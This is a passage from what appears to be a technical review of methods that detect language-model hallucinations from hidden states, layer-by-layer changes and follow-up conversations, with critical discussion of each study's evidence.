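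Training with correctness labels doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the correct option. They compared these predictions with accuracy, the probability the model actually gave to the correct option, and with consistency, a measure of how concentrated its probability was on any single option. A model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of three others has an accuracy of 0.01 but a consistency of 0.88.

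On arithmetic problems similar to those in training, the predictions of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On unfamiliar medical topics, consistency had the stronger correlation, at 0.94 compared with 0.81 for accuracy. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science or medicine.

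ARS is more exposed to this problem because its map is trained without correctness labels. But consistency was the signal that carried over to new subjects, so a map trained on agreement may transfer too. The experiment is only indirect evidence about ARS, since it used fairly small models that answered without a reasoning trace.

Stability may also duplicate the information in a model's confidence. When a single word such as "yes" or "no" settles the answer, noise changes the answer only if it overcomes the favoured word's lead, so stability is just another measure of that lead. For example, if the noise shifts the lead with a standard deviation of 1, a lead of 2 is lost about 2% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 31% of the time.

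*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) found this pattern in image classifiers. On clean images, testing whether small changes altered the prediction was a noisier way to measure confidence and took more computation. The test added information when noise or deliberate manipulation had made the classifier overconfident. Zhang and colleagues show that ARS outperforms perplexity, which averages the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, but they don't compare the raw stability score with the model's confidence in its first word.

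Agents that search for information have a similar problem. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its hidden states at the fourth step. Questions whose hidden states were more similar across runs had runs that varied less in length. A monitor using only three partial runs per question predicted, with an AUROC of 0.81, which questions would produce variable behaviour.

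Similarity did not predict whether the answers were right. It averaged 0.903 for questions the agent usually answered correctly and 0.932 for questions where it mostly repeated a wrong answer, and the two groups overlapped. Much of the similarity came from runs that had retrieved the same documents. Mehta and Datta conclude that their measure detects stability, not correctness.

Grading may have made this comparison less reliable. The agent was graded wrong in all ten runs on 23 questions, but in a later experiment on 100 questions, with more lenient answer matching, the same agent was consistently correct on 89. So some of the "confidently wrong" answers were probably right but worded differently from the expected answers. The study's measure also compares how runs unfold, and it didn't predict whether the final answers agreed, so it is only a rough parallel to ARS.

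Zhang and colleagues don't test ARS separately on consistently wrong answers, but their TruthfulQA result is partial evidence that it can help detect them. Shaping improved the labelled probe on this test, where one would expect a model to repeat popular misconceptions consistently. The improvement may not come from information about stability, though, because the probe learned from correctness labels and 512 numbers can hold much more than an answer's stability. Qwen3-8B may also have learned the right answers to questions about the best-known misconceptions, so that its remaining errors are unstable.

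A direct test would keep only the answers that stay the same under all the noise and measure how well ARS separates the true ones from the false. An AUROC near 0.5 would confirm the objection. If the AUROC were clearly higher, comparing it with that of a probe on the original states would show whether shaping preserves evidence of truth that stability alone can't provide.

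## What do learned sequence models and layer-by-layer changes add?

A drift score reduces a path to a number with a fixed formula, and a high score can indicate an error in one model and a correct answer in another. A small network can instead learn from labelled examples which patterns in the whole path accompany errors. Such networks often detect errors better than a probe on a single hidden state, but they also receive more hidden states, may use their order, and often have more parameters. An experiment has to vary these factors separately to show that the shape of the path matters.

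### Differential equations over token states

*HD-NDEs* follows the last-layer hidden states from token to token, because a probe on the final token can miss an early error. The paper illustrates this with two answers to the same question that differ only in the middle. When it reduces each hidden state to one number, the two paths coincide at first, separate where the wording differs, and nearly meet again at the end. A probe on the last token would then have little information to distinguish the answers. This illustration probably exaggerates the problem, because each hidden state has thousands of coordinates, and attention may have preserved traces of the error in the information that the single number leaves out.

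The detector keeps a running summary of the text, z, and a differential equation determines how fast z changes. In the simplest version, dz/dt = f(t, z), where f is a neural network. Once z has its starting value, this equation fixes everything that follows, so the starting value must already contain whatever the detector knows about the text. Another version, a controlled differential equation, lets the token states steer the summary. In steps of one token, it is approximately

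zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + f(t, zₜ) · (yₜ₊₁ − yₜ)

Here yₜ is the hidden state of token t, compressed to 1,024 numbers. The bracketed term is the displacement between neighbouring tokens, so this version is a learned form of drift detection in which f sets how much each movement counts, based on the text so far. Another version adds random noise. In every version, a simple classifier turns the summary into a probability of hallucination. The equation describes the detector's summary, not a law that the language model follows.

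The main test used about 2,100 statements about companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions. GPT-4o had reversed the meaning of statements by changing only a few words, such as "orbits the sun" to "doesn't orbit the sun". Averaged over the four topics and six open models, the controlled version had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for Azaria and Mitchell's probe on the last token. When the detectors were trained on the other three topics and tested on inventions, the AUROCs were 0.80 and 0.65. Both detectors averaged 0.86 on TruthfulQA, for which the paper had chosen pairs of correct and incorrect answers with wording as different as possible, and the last token already separated these well. The path therefore helps most where the last token is least informative, as would be expected from the paper's argument.

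It is less clear that the equations cause the improvement. The simplest version, which receives no new input along the way, averaged 0.70 on the edited statements, so more than half of the gain over the probe does not depend on token-by-token updates. The network f has eight to ten layers, and results improved with more layers. The baselines don't include an ordinary recurrent network with the same token states as input. The edits may also leave a clue, because a detector that receives every token can learn to spot an added "not".

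### Scoring solutions at step boundaries

*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) presents a detector that picks the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. For each solution, the detector takes the last-layer hidden state of the token just before each step boundary. It passes these vectors through a small Transformer encoder, which uses attention to update each vector with information from all the others. It then averages the encoder's outputs and computes a single score from the average. The detector has about 2 million parameters in total.

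It learns from the language model's own attempts. Li and Zhu sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and labelled them by whether the final answer was correct. For a correct solution with score s and an incorrect one with score r, the loss is

log(1 + e^−(s − r))

If the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss compares only solutions to the same problem, so the detector can't reduce the loss just by recognising easy problems.

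Li and Zhu tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on four sets of mathematics problems. When choosing among eight solutions, HSRM matched or beat a 55-million-parameter verifier that reads the text in 15 of the 16 settings. It also beat this verifier in all six settings with Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model still did better than HSRM on the harder problems. HSRM beat the best simple measure, such as the solution's total log-probability or its length, by an average of just 0.6 points. This comparison favors the simple measures, because Li and Zhu picked the best one for each setting after seeing the results.

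Most of HSRM's advantage seems to come from using hidden states at all. On grade-school problems with the smallest Qwen3 model, the AUROC within each problem was 0.519 for a similar-sized network given only the text, 0.691 using the solution's last hidden state, and 0.714 using the full sequence of step states. The gain from 0.691 to 0.714 is about the size of the variation between training runs. The gain from 0.519 to 0.691 overstates the benefit of hidden states, because the text network was trained from scratch on solutions to a few hundred problems.

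The order of the steps made no measurable difference. Li and Zhu replaced HSRM's encoder with a network that processes each step separately and averages the results. Both versions had an average AUROC of 0.614 over eight combinations of model and dataset. This is unsurprising, since the encoder they describe receives no information about each step's position except what the hidden states contain. If the code matches the description, shuffling the steps would not change the score, and HSRM detects hallucinations from a collection of states without using the shape of their path.

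Including more of the path can even make the detector worse. With Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.672 when the detector used the whole trace and 0.884 when it used only the text after the thinking ended. Li and Zhu suggest that states in the middle of a trace can reflect a wrong idea that the model later drops. This explanation fits the evidence that models often reach a correct answer after a mistake. Such corrected mistakes are a problem for any method that judges the outcome from the whole path.

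### Changes from layer to layer

Other methods track changes from layer to layer, as Ding and colleagues did with a fixed formula. *HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) compares each token's hidden state with its state two layers higher, using cosine similarity and the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For example, if this requires moving a fifth of a distribution by a distance of 3, the Wasserstein distance is 0.6. The method makes the same comparisons for the attention outputs and averages all the results over the tokens. It then adds features of the token probabilities, such as the model's lowest confidence in any of its preferred tokens, and a two-layer network turns the combined list into a score.

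With Llama-2-7B, HalluShift reached an AUROC of 0.90 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.79 for HaloScope, the next-best method. HaloScope did better on a reading-comprehension dataset, scoring 0.94 to HalluShift's 0.88. Part of HalluShift's lead on TruthfulQA may come from training on labelled answers. It trained on three quarters of each dataset, using labels made by automatically comparing answers with reference answers. HaloScope learns from unlabelled text, and the other methods in that comparison use no correctness labels either.

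The layer features alone reached an AUROC of 0.85 on TruthfulQA, and adding the probability features raised it to 0.90. Dasgupta and colleagues report no result for the probability features alone, so it is unclear how much the layer changes add to ordinary uncertainty measures. The full detector's AUROC fell to 0.81 when the compared layers were eight apart.

*ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines what drives each layer's update to a hidden state. The update is the sum of contributions from attention and from the feed-forward network that follows it. The paper's score uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, here on a scale from 0 to 1, to compare two distributions over the context tokens. The first is how much attention each token receives, and the second is how strongly the update points towards each token's hidden state. For example, if two tokens receive 0.9 and 0.1 of the attention,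 the score is 0 when the update's distribution is also 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.53 when it is 0.1 and 0.9.

They interpret a low score as an update driven by attention and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network has added knowledge stored in the model's weights. This reading is indirect because the score doesn't measure the feed-forward network's output separately.

The ICR Probe averages over the tokens to get one number per layer, then classifies this short list with a network of fewer than 16,000 parameters. Azaria and Mitchell's probe has about 110,000. Across three models and four datasets, the ICR Probe had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the larger probe, and it scored higher in 10 of the 12 model-dataset combinations. This lead can't be due to extra capacity, but it may be due to the short input, since a network that receives a few dozen numbers has less opportunity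 to memorise its training examples than one that receives several thousand.

The comparison with attention provides only part of the signal. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the real attention with a uniform distribution, the AUROC for Gemma-2 fell by 0.03 to 0.06 but stayed above 0.77, so most of the information lies in how concentrated the update is on particular context tokens. Removing the middle third of the layers hurt detection most on three datasets, but on HaluEval the deepest layers mattered more.

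### What each axis can locate

The path of hidden states along the text could be used to locate a wrong sentence, and the path across layers could show where in the model a token's state changed unusually. Most of these detectors locate neither, because they produce one score for the whole text. HalluShift and the ICR Probe also average over tokens before classifying, which removes information about where in the text a change occurred.

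Zhang and colleagues tried their probe on single tokens. One model gave an area as "18.5 hectares" when the right answer was 100 hectares. The probe gave "hectares" a 4% chance of being correct and the digit "8" a 99% chance. Zhang and colleagues count the low score for "hectares" as a success, although the unit was correct and the error was in the number.

Jeong, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs*, try to locate both the token and the layer where a hallucination arises. At each layer, they apply the model's output layer to find the top candidate for the next token and its closest alternatives. They then keep only a few directions that separate these candidates, so that they measure movement relevant to the model's choice of token.

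These directions change with depth, so the coordinates have to be aligned before points can be compared. If the axes turned by 90 degrees, a point that had not moved would appear to go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. Jeong and colleagues then measure the length of each step between layers, its turning angle, and how far the chosen directions have shifted, which they call subspace drift. A small recurrent network, trained on labels from a ChatGPT model, turns these measurements into a score.

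Detection was fairly weak. On HaluEval, AUROCs across five open models ranged from 0.62 to 0.76 for question answering, 0.58 to 0.63 for summaries, and 0.52 to 0.58 for dialogue. The main results don't compare the method with any other detector, so they don't show whether the flow measurements improve on a simple probe.

The network also scores each combination of token and layer, and the highest score marks the suspected origin of the error. The language model then regenerates the text from that token, while a clamp limits the step length at that layer. If the limit is 2 and a step has length 5, the clamp shortens it to 2 and leaves the other directions unchanged. For Llama 3, this reduced the share of hallucinated answers in question answering from 15.1% to 7.7%. Across the five models, the relative reduction was 17% to 49% for question answering but only 2% to 7% for summaries.

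Only answers already labelled as hallucinated went through this procedure, so the hallucination rate couldn't rise, and a second attempt would have corrected some of them anyway. Jeong and colleagues try to separate these effects with runs that only regenerate the text or that intervene at a random layer. They don't compare the chosen token with a human judgement of where the error begins, and a rewritten answer can be correct even if the rewriting started in the wrong place.

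### Both axes on the same data

*Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about where the gains come from, by changing the detector's input while keeping the data the same. The detector receives only the displacement of each token's hidden state from one layer to the next, not the states themselves. The displacements form one long sequence, with the first token's path through all the layers followed by the second token's, and so on. A 50-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 displacements. An LSTM, a recurrent network with 4.8 million parameters here, processes the sequence and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The labelled examples are questions followed by a correct or an incorrect answer option.

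They had first tried fixed formulas across the layers, including movement length, acceleration and curvature. Length worked best, but no formula was reliable across datasets and models.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Each column is labeled with the training dataset, and the figures are average accuracies (%) on eight other datasets. ARC and OpenBookQA contain multiple-choice science questions.

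| Input to the classifier | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One middle-layer state (linear probe) | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| All hidden states, in order | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| All layer displacements, in order | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| All layer displacements, order ignored | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Displacements at one layer, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | – |
| Displacements at all layers, final token | 73.7 | 76.1 | – |

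Across the three training sets, the linear probe averaged 68.9% accuracy, the LSTM on hidden states 76.7%, and the LSTM on displacements 77.5%. Replacing the probe with an LSTM that reads the full grid of hidden states added about 8 points, and switching from hidden states to displacements added less than 1. Displacements helped considerably after training on OpenBookQA, hurt after training on ARC-Challenge, and made little difference after training on ARC-Easy. In a separate test on toxic language, displacements did better on an unfamiliar dataset in three of four models, but hidden states did better on familiar data in all four. Using displacements may keep the detector from relying on some features of its training data, but most of the gain comes from the larger input and the LSTM.

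Order seems to matter more here than it did for HSRM. Ignoring it lowered the average from 77.5% to 72.9%, but the classifier that ignores order is also a different kind of network, which may explain part of the drop. Training the same LSTM on shuffled displacements would be a cleaner test.

Following only the final token through the layers improved on the linear probe by 3 to 5 points, while following all tokens at one layer gave no improvement. Using the full grid of tokens and layers added another 5.6 points after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 0.3 after training on ARC-Easy.

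None of the inputs contains drift between steps, so this doesn't show that such drift is useless. Even in the single-layer version, every displacement is a change between two layers at the same token, not from one token to the next. Answer options are also often just a word or phrase, so they have few token-to-token changes to measure.

Some of the individual results behind the averages are also odd. Damirchi and colleagues describe their method's losses to the probe as marginal, but after training on questions about social situations, it was 16 points behind on a test of common sense. After training on ARC-Challenge, it reached 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. A general signature of truth could help with a new dataset, but it is surprising that it would work so much better than training on that dataset. The format of the answers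 may be involved.

Vilas and colleagues compared fixed formulas across layers and across steps, using reasoning traces that the models wrote themselves. None of the learned methods here has been tested this way, and Damirchi and colleagues leave such traces to future work. One could train the same network separately on hidden states, displacements between layers and displacements between steps, all from the same traces with labelled first errors. If the displacements between steps located those errors better than the hidden states did, with the same number of parameters, the advantage would have to come from the movement.

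## Do the signals hold up in long texts and on unfamiliar subjects?

Hallucination researchers use "long-form" for two kinds of text. One is a long reasoning trace with a single checkable answer, such as forty lines of algebra ending in x = 3. The other is long factual prose, such as a biography with thirty separate claims about dates, places and jobs. Later lines of algebra usually depend on earlier ones, but a biography can get the birthplace wrong and still list the prizes correctly.

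*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) tests how far errors spread in factual prose. The researchers made the first sentences of model-written biographies less accurate, then had the model continue from the altered openings. Accuracy fell by about 14% in the first sentence but by only 0.5% in the second. A score for whether errors have taken over the text so far would therefore have little to measure in a biography, and a detector would have to judge each claim separately.

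### Tests on reasoning and on factual prose

Almost all the evidence on drift between steps comes from reasoning tasks. Lu and colleagues designed their streaming detector for long traces with explicit steps, and Alvarez and Baheri used mathematical solutions and short factual answers. No study covered here measures drift between a model's own step vectors in long factual prose and checks it against labels for each claim, though three recent methods come close.

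*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) presents a detector for factual errors in individual steps of medical reasoning. The detector follows each step through the model's layers but doesn't compare one step with the next.

In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) measure how widely a text's token states spread at one layer. They put the states in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several perpendicular directions. The score is the number of singular values within a chosen factor of the largest. If the values are 100, 40, 12 and 5 and the factor is 10, the score is 3. They expect a higher score for false text, because the model may represent both the claim and information that conflicts with it.

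The score reportedly outperforms other detectors on two annotated datasets. However, shuffling the token states would leave the singular values unchanged, so the score doesn't measure movement. It also gives only one number per text, so it can't identify which claim is false.

Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, come closest to testing drift in factual prose. They run finished texts through a separate embedding model to get a vector for each token. They then fit two linear maps, one on correct texts and the other on hallucinated texts, to predict each token's vector from the previous token's. The score for a new text is the hallucination map's error minus the correct map's error. If these errors are 5 and 6, the score is −1, which suggests a hallucination.

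The test on long prose used 238 biographies with 1,908 labelled sentences, with 206 biographies for fitting and 32 for testing. The reported score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises what share of a detector's flags are right as it catches more errors. Random guessing gets a score roughly equal to the share of sentences that are false. SelfCheckGPT, an older method, samples several answers and compares them.

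| Sentences to find | Guessing | SelfCheckGPT | Best embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All false sentences | 0.730 | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| Serious errors in partly correct biographies | 0.297 | 0.460 | 0.541 |
| Correct sentences | 0.270 | 0.442 | 0.424 |

These results are encouraging for finding false sentences, but they don't show that movement matters. If hallucinated tokens lie in a different region, the map fitted to hallucinated texts would predict them better even in shuffled order. Wilson and Akrout don't compare their method with a classifier that uses each vector separately. The vectors also come from separate embedding models, so they aren't the hidden states of the model that wrote the biographies. When Wilson and Akrout fitted the maps on one embedding model and applied them to another, balanced accuracy on the biographies fell from 65–69% to 50–60%, where 50% is guessing.

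### False alarms in long texts

When a detector raises an alarm at the first score above its threshold, the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the text. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it flags about 48% of correct 32-step traces.

Lowering that figure to 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.16% per step. The higher threshold would also cut the share of wrong steps caught from 35% to 10%, assuming the scores of correct and wrong steps follow normal distributions with the same spread and an AUROC of 0.88. Lu and colleagues reached that AUROC on their Llama traces, so a detector with a respectable AUROC can still work poorly as an alarm.

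Neighbouring steps in real traces share much of their context, so their scores are not independent and tend to rise and fall together. If false alarms always came in runs of four steps, a 32-step trace would have only eight independent chances of a false alarm, and the detector would flag 15% of correct traces. If all 32 steps rose and fell together, it would flag 2%. The average number of false alarms per trace is 0.64 in every case, but when steps are dependent, those false alarms fall in fewer traces.

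The subject can also create dependence between steps. A detector might flag 2% of correct steps on average but 4% on an unfamiliar branch of chemistry. If the steps were otherwise independent, it would flag at least one step in 73% of correct 32-step traces from that branch, and an average over all subjects would not show this.

Itkin measured dependence between token scores using a recurrent detector that doesn't read hidden states. Neighbouring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the dependence extended over about 22 tokens. Itkin estimates that if each token were an independent chance of a false alarm, limiting false alarms to 1% of correct 120-token texts would require a rate near 0.01% per token. With the measured dependence, 120 tokens may amount to only five or six independent chances, which would raise the allowable rate to roughly 0.2%. Sentence scores could be less dependent than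 token scores, since a sentence is often about 22 tokens long.

A detector can also add up evidence over several tokens. Itkin uses a rule called CUSUM, which keeps a running sum of the scores and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. With an alarm level of 4, two successive scores of 2 raise an alarm, but scores of 3, −2 and −2 do not. At one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, this rule shortened the average delay of a nonlinear token classifier from 17.9 to 13.4 tokens, counting only the hallucinations it caught. Replacing a linear classifier with the nonlinear one had shortened the delay more, from 30.8 to 17.9 tokens. CUSUM would probably help a drift detector less, because a jump may last only one step and leave little to add up.

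Longer texts can be easier to judge as a whole. Wilson and Akrout pool the prediction errors of all tokens, so noise in individual tokens partly cancels out. With their smallest embedding model, the AUROC on HaluEval summaries was 0.877 overall and 0.966 on summaries of at least 150 tokens. But a pooled score doesn't show which sentence to check.

### Probes for invented names, dates and citations

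The strongest evidence on long factual prose comes from probes that don't use movement. Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts on general topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, such as names, dates and references, and searched the web for evidence. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it unsupported or couldn't find enough information.

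The labels are useful but noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a separate check with errors planted in Wikipedia passages, the labeling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

A linear probe then scored each token from its hidden state near the top of the model. An entity's score is the highest among its tokens, because the error may lie in only one of them, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the language model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B. The training data included neither the medical questions in HealthBench nor the mathematics set.

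| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.742 | 0.665 | 0.938 | 0.782 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.719 | 0.654 | 0.910 | 0.852 |
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.918 | 0.845 |
| LoRA probe | 0.894 | 0.896 | 0.965 | 0.885 |

The probes perform no worse on unfamiliar medical questions, a much better result than most trained detectors achieve on new data. The table also shows that results on short answers are a poor guide to results on long texts, since token entropy beats the linear probe on trivia but scores 0.11 lower on LongFact.

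Linear probes trained only on trivia also did worse on long texts, scoring about 0.10 AUROC below probes trained on long texts, and more trivia examples didn't close the gap. When both were tested on trivia, the probes trained on long texts were behind by less than 0.05. Many of the trajectory and contrastive methods have results only for short answers or mathematics, so their AUROCs could also overstate how well they would work on a long text such as a biography.

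The size of the unit being checked also matters. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested whole claims in Llama-3-8B's long answers to 200 LongFact prompts and found that neither token probability nor entropy predicted their correctness better than chance. A claim contains many words, and uncertainty about phrasing can hide uncertainty about the fact. A name or date leaves less room for rephrasing, which may explain why Obeso and colleagues got a moderate AUROC from the same kind of signal.

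Label noise makes the probes' results harder to interpret. If the test labels were as noisy as those in the check with planted errors, a detector that classified every entity correctly would reach an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against them, whatever the share of false entities. The LoRA probe scores higher than that, so either the labels on ordinary answers are more accurate than those in the check, or the probe has partly learned to predict Claude's labeling mistakes.

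The best probes catch about 70% of hallucinated entities at a threshold where they wrongly flag 10% of true ones. A text with 40 true entities would contain about four false flags. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. When they made a model abstain as soon as a token's score got too high, it lost about half of its correct answers in order to reduce hallucinations meaningfully.

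These static probes are the baseline for drift methods to beat. The labelled texts are public, so researchers could add the change in hidden state between neighbouring tokens or sentences to a probe's input and measure whether its AUROC rises. Drift might be most useful for errors that link real entities wrongly, such as the claim that Marie Curie was born in Paris, because that claim contains no invented name for an entity probe to detect.

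### Spikes in a follow-up conversation

Trained detectors often fail on new subjects. GeoReason's student fell to near chance on two datasets left out of its training, and a map that ARS learned from mathematics added only about 0.01 to a probe's AUROC on trivia. In *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) look for a more general signal by continuing the conversation after the model has answered.

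Their method, SpikeScore, sends the model 19 follow-up prompts that gradually become more demanding, such as "Great! Continue." and "Reflect on what you've said so far." A probe like Azaria and Mitchell's scores the original answer and each reply from the hidden states of its last token. The 20 scores form a curve, and SpikeScore is its largest second difference, ignoring the sign:

max |sₖ₊₁ − 2sₖ + sₖ₋₁|

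For scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3, the second differences are 0.4 and −1.0, so SpikeScore is 1.0. A steady rise through 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gives a SpikeScore of 0.

The idea is that a model changes its answer more abruptly when its first one was wrong. One trivia question asked for a satirical musical about L. Ron Hubbard, and the model answered *The Book of Mormon*. When prompted to reflect, it named the right show, but one turn later it went back to *The Book of Mormon*.

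Deng and colleagues trained the probe on one of six datasets and tested it on the other five. The datasets cover trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics. The table gives AUROCs averaged over all six choices of training set.

| Model | Probe on the first answer | ICR Probe | SpikeScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.569 | 0.746 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.576 | 0.744 | 0.786 |
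| Qwen3-8B | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.579 | 0.744 | 0.787 |

The conversation adds information, since the same kind of probe is not much better than chance when it reads only the first answer. Even perplexity's score, which requires no training, improved from 0.64 to 0.72 for Llama-3.1-8B when Deng and colleagues measured spikes in perplexity over the conversation. SpikeScore beats the ICR Probe by about 0.04 for two models and by 0.01 or less for the other two, but it requires 19 extra replies. A simpler method would be to count how often the model changes its answer during the same conversation, but Deng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

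This evidence covers unfamiliar subjects but not long-form text, because the original answers are mostly short and the detector adds the length itself. The detector also measures how a probe's score changes between turns, rather than how a hidden state moves between steps of one text.

SpikeScore's AUROC levelled off after 15 to 20 turns and slipped slightly in conversations of up to 50 turns, because correct answers eventually began to waver too.

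Deng and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the probability that a hallucinated answer has a higher SpikeScore than a correct one is at least 0.775. One condition is that the average SpikeScore of hallucinated answers is more than twice that of correct ones, and others limit how widely the scores vary. They took these conditions from measurements on the test datasets, so the proof doesn't guarantee the same separation on a new subject.

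Deng and colleagues tested whether spikes simply reflect a lack of training in staying consistent over a long conversation. They compared two models with versions that developers had fine-tuned for more coherent dialogue. The average AUROC rose from 0.741 to 0.746 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.747 to 0.749 for Qwen3-4B, although results on single datasets moved in both directions. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because Deng and colleagues don't report how much more consistent the tuned models became, and the developers of the tuned Qwen3 model were mainly trying to improve its use of tools.

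In another test, the models were told never to contradict the user or point out mistakes. SpikeScore's AUROC changed by less than 0.02 for all four models, apparently because the models often stopped following the instruction after four or five turns. A wrong answer that a model defends steadily for all 20 turns would still produce no spike, so SpikeScore probably has the same difficulty with consistent errors as ARS.

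### Reading one model's text with another

A detector can use the hidden states of a different model from the one that wrote the text. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe built on one model to judge another model's answers, AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) tests whether an outside model can even work better than the model that wrote the text.

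Gupta and Buscaldi's classifiers label each token as the start of a hallucinated passage, a continuation of one, or neither. Treating the start separately makes sense if it carries a stronger signal than the rest, which Snel and colleagues tested in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025). Gupta and Buscaldi use hidden states from five attention layers and five feed-forward layers and report the area under the precision–recall curve for finding starts.

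On text by Mistral-7B, the best classifier scored 0.221 with Mistral's own hidden states and 0.242 with those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of the size. Guessing would score 0.005. The test set contained only 57 starts, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier once, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Mistral's own states worked better with the two simplest classifiers. Gupta and Buscaldi present the result as preliminary and don't claim that outside models are better in general.

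If another model's hidden states reveal a false passage about as well as those of the model that wrote it, the signal need not come from the writing model's states drifting away from its learned knowledge. The other model's states may just reflect that the text is implausible. A check on the choice of layers also casts doubt on the drift explanation. Gupta and Buscaldi had chosen layers where the average hallucinated state differed most in direction from the average correct one, but for SmolLM2 a random set of layers worked about as well or better.

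### Small models and rarer errors

The models in these studies are small or fairly old by the standards of late 2026.

| Study | Models | Parameters | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, distilled DeepSeek-R1 | 7–8 billion | 2024–2025 |
| Raimondi and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna | 7–8 billion | 2023–2024 |
| Deng and colleagues, main tests | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3 | 3–14 billion | 2024–2025 |
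| Obeso and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral Small | 7–70 billion | 2024–2025 |
| Gupta and Buscaldi, text writers | TinyLlama, SmolLM2, Mistral | 1–7 billion | 2023–2024 |

The effect of model size is unclear even within this range. SpikeScore worked better on the larger model of each family. Obeso and colleagues found that probes built on larger models were better detectors, but that all probes did worse on text written by larger models. A small model may not know enough to recognise a large model's obscure but true claims. The hidden states of closed frontier models are not public, so we don't know whether drift accompanies their errors or how often their correct steps would trigger an alarm.

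Better models make fewer mistakes, so each alarm is more likely to be false. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) used GPT-5 mini to label whole LongFact answers of up to 1,024 tokens. Depending on the subset, 85% to 91% of the answers from Llama-3.1-8B counted as hallucinated, compared with 4% to 5% from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The two models differ in more than size, and the labels are limited by GPT-5 mini's knowledge. With a limit of 256 tokens, the larger model's share was higher, at 11% to 15%, which is odd because shorter answers have less room for errors.

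Suppose a detector catches 70% of false entities and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, which is roughly what the best entity probes achieve. If 30% of the entities are false, 75% of its flags are right, but if only 3% are false, that drops to 18%, even though its AUROC is the same.

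## Do the detectors read the reasoning or an easier clue?

A detector can predict wrong answers well without using the reasoning. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model gets 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right. A detector that flags every trace on a hard question has an AUROC of 0.80, although it can't distinguish a right trace from a wrong one on the same question.

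The easier clues include the question's difficulty, the wording of the final answer, the length of the trace, hedging words such as "maybe", and the way a benchmark's makers wrote its false answers. Hidden states can carry all of these because attention passes on information from the question and everything written so far.

### Changing the answer but not the reasoning

*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much detectors depend on the final answer by editing the traces in two ways. FORCE replaces the final answer of every trace with the correct one, in a standard wording. REMOVE deletes the lines that announce the answer. Both edits leave the reasoning and the original labels unchanged, so a detector that relies on the reasoning should work about as well as before.

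Suppose a model has to find the average speed of a train that covers 120 kilometres between three and five o'clock, and writes:

1. The journey takes three hours.
2. v = 120/3 = 40
3. The train's average speed is 40 km/h.

FORCE changes the last line to 60 km/h, and REMOVE deletes it. The trace counts as wrong in both versions.

The tests covered eight detectors, five models and four benchmarks, with ten traces per question. One detector was RACE, which Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) designed for reasoning traces. It combines four signals: agreement between sampled traces, uncertainty about the answer, how well the reasoning matches the answer, and how coherent the reasoning is.

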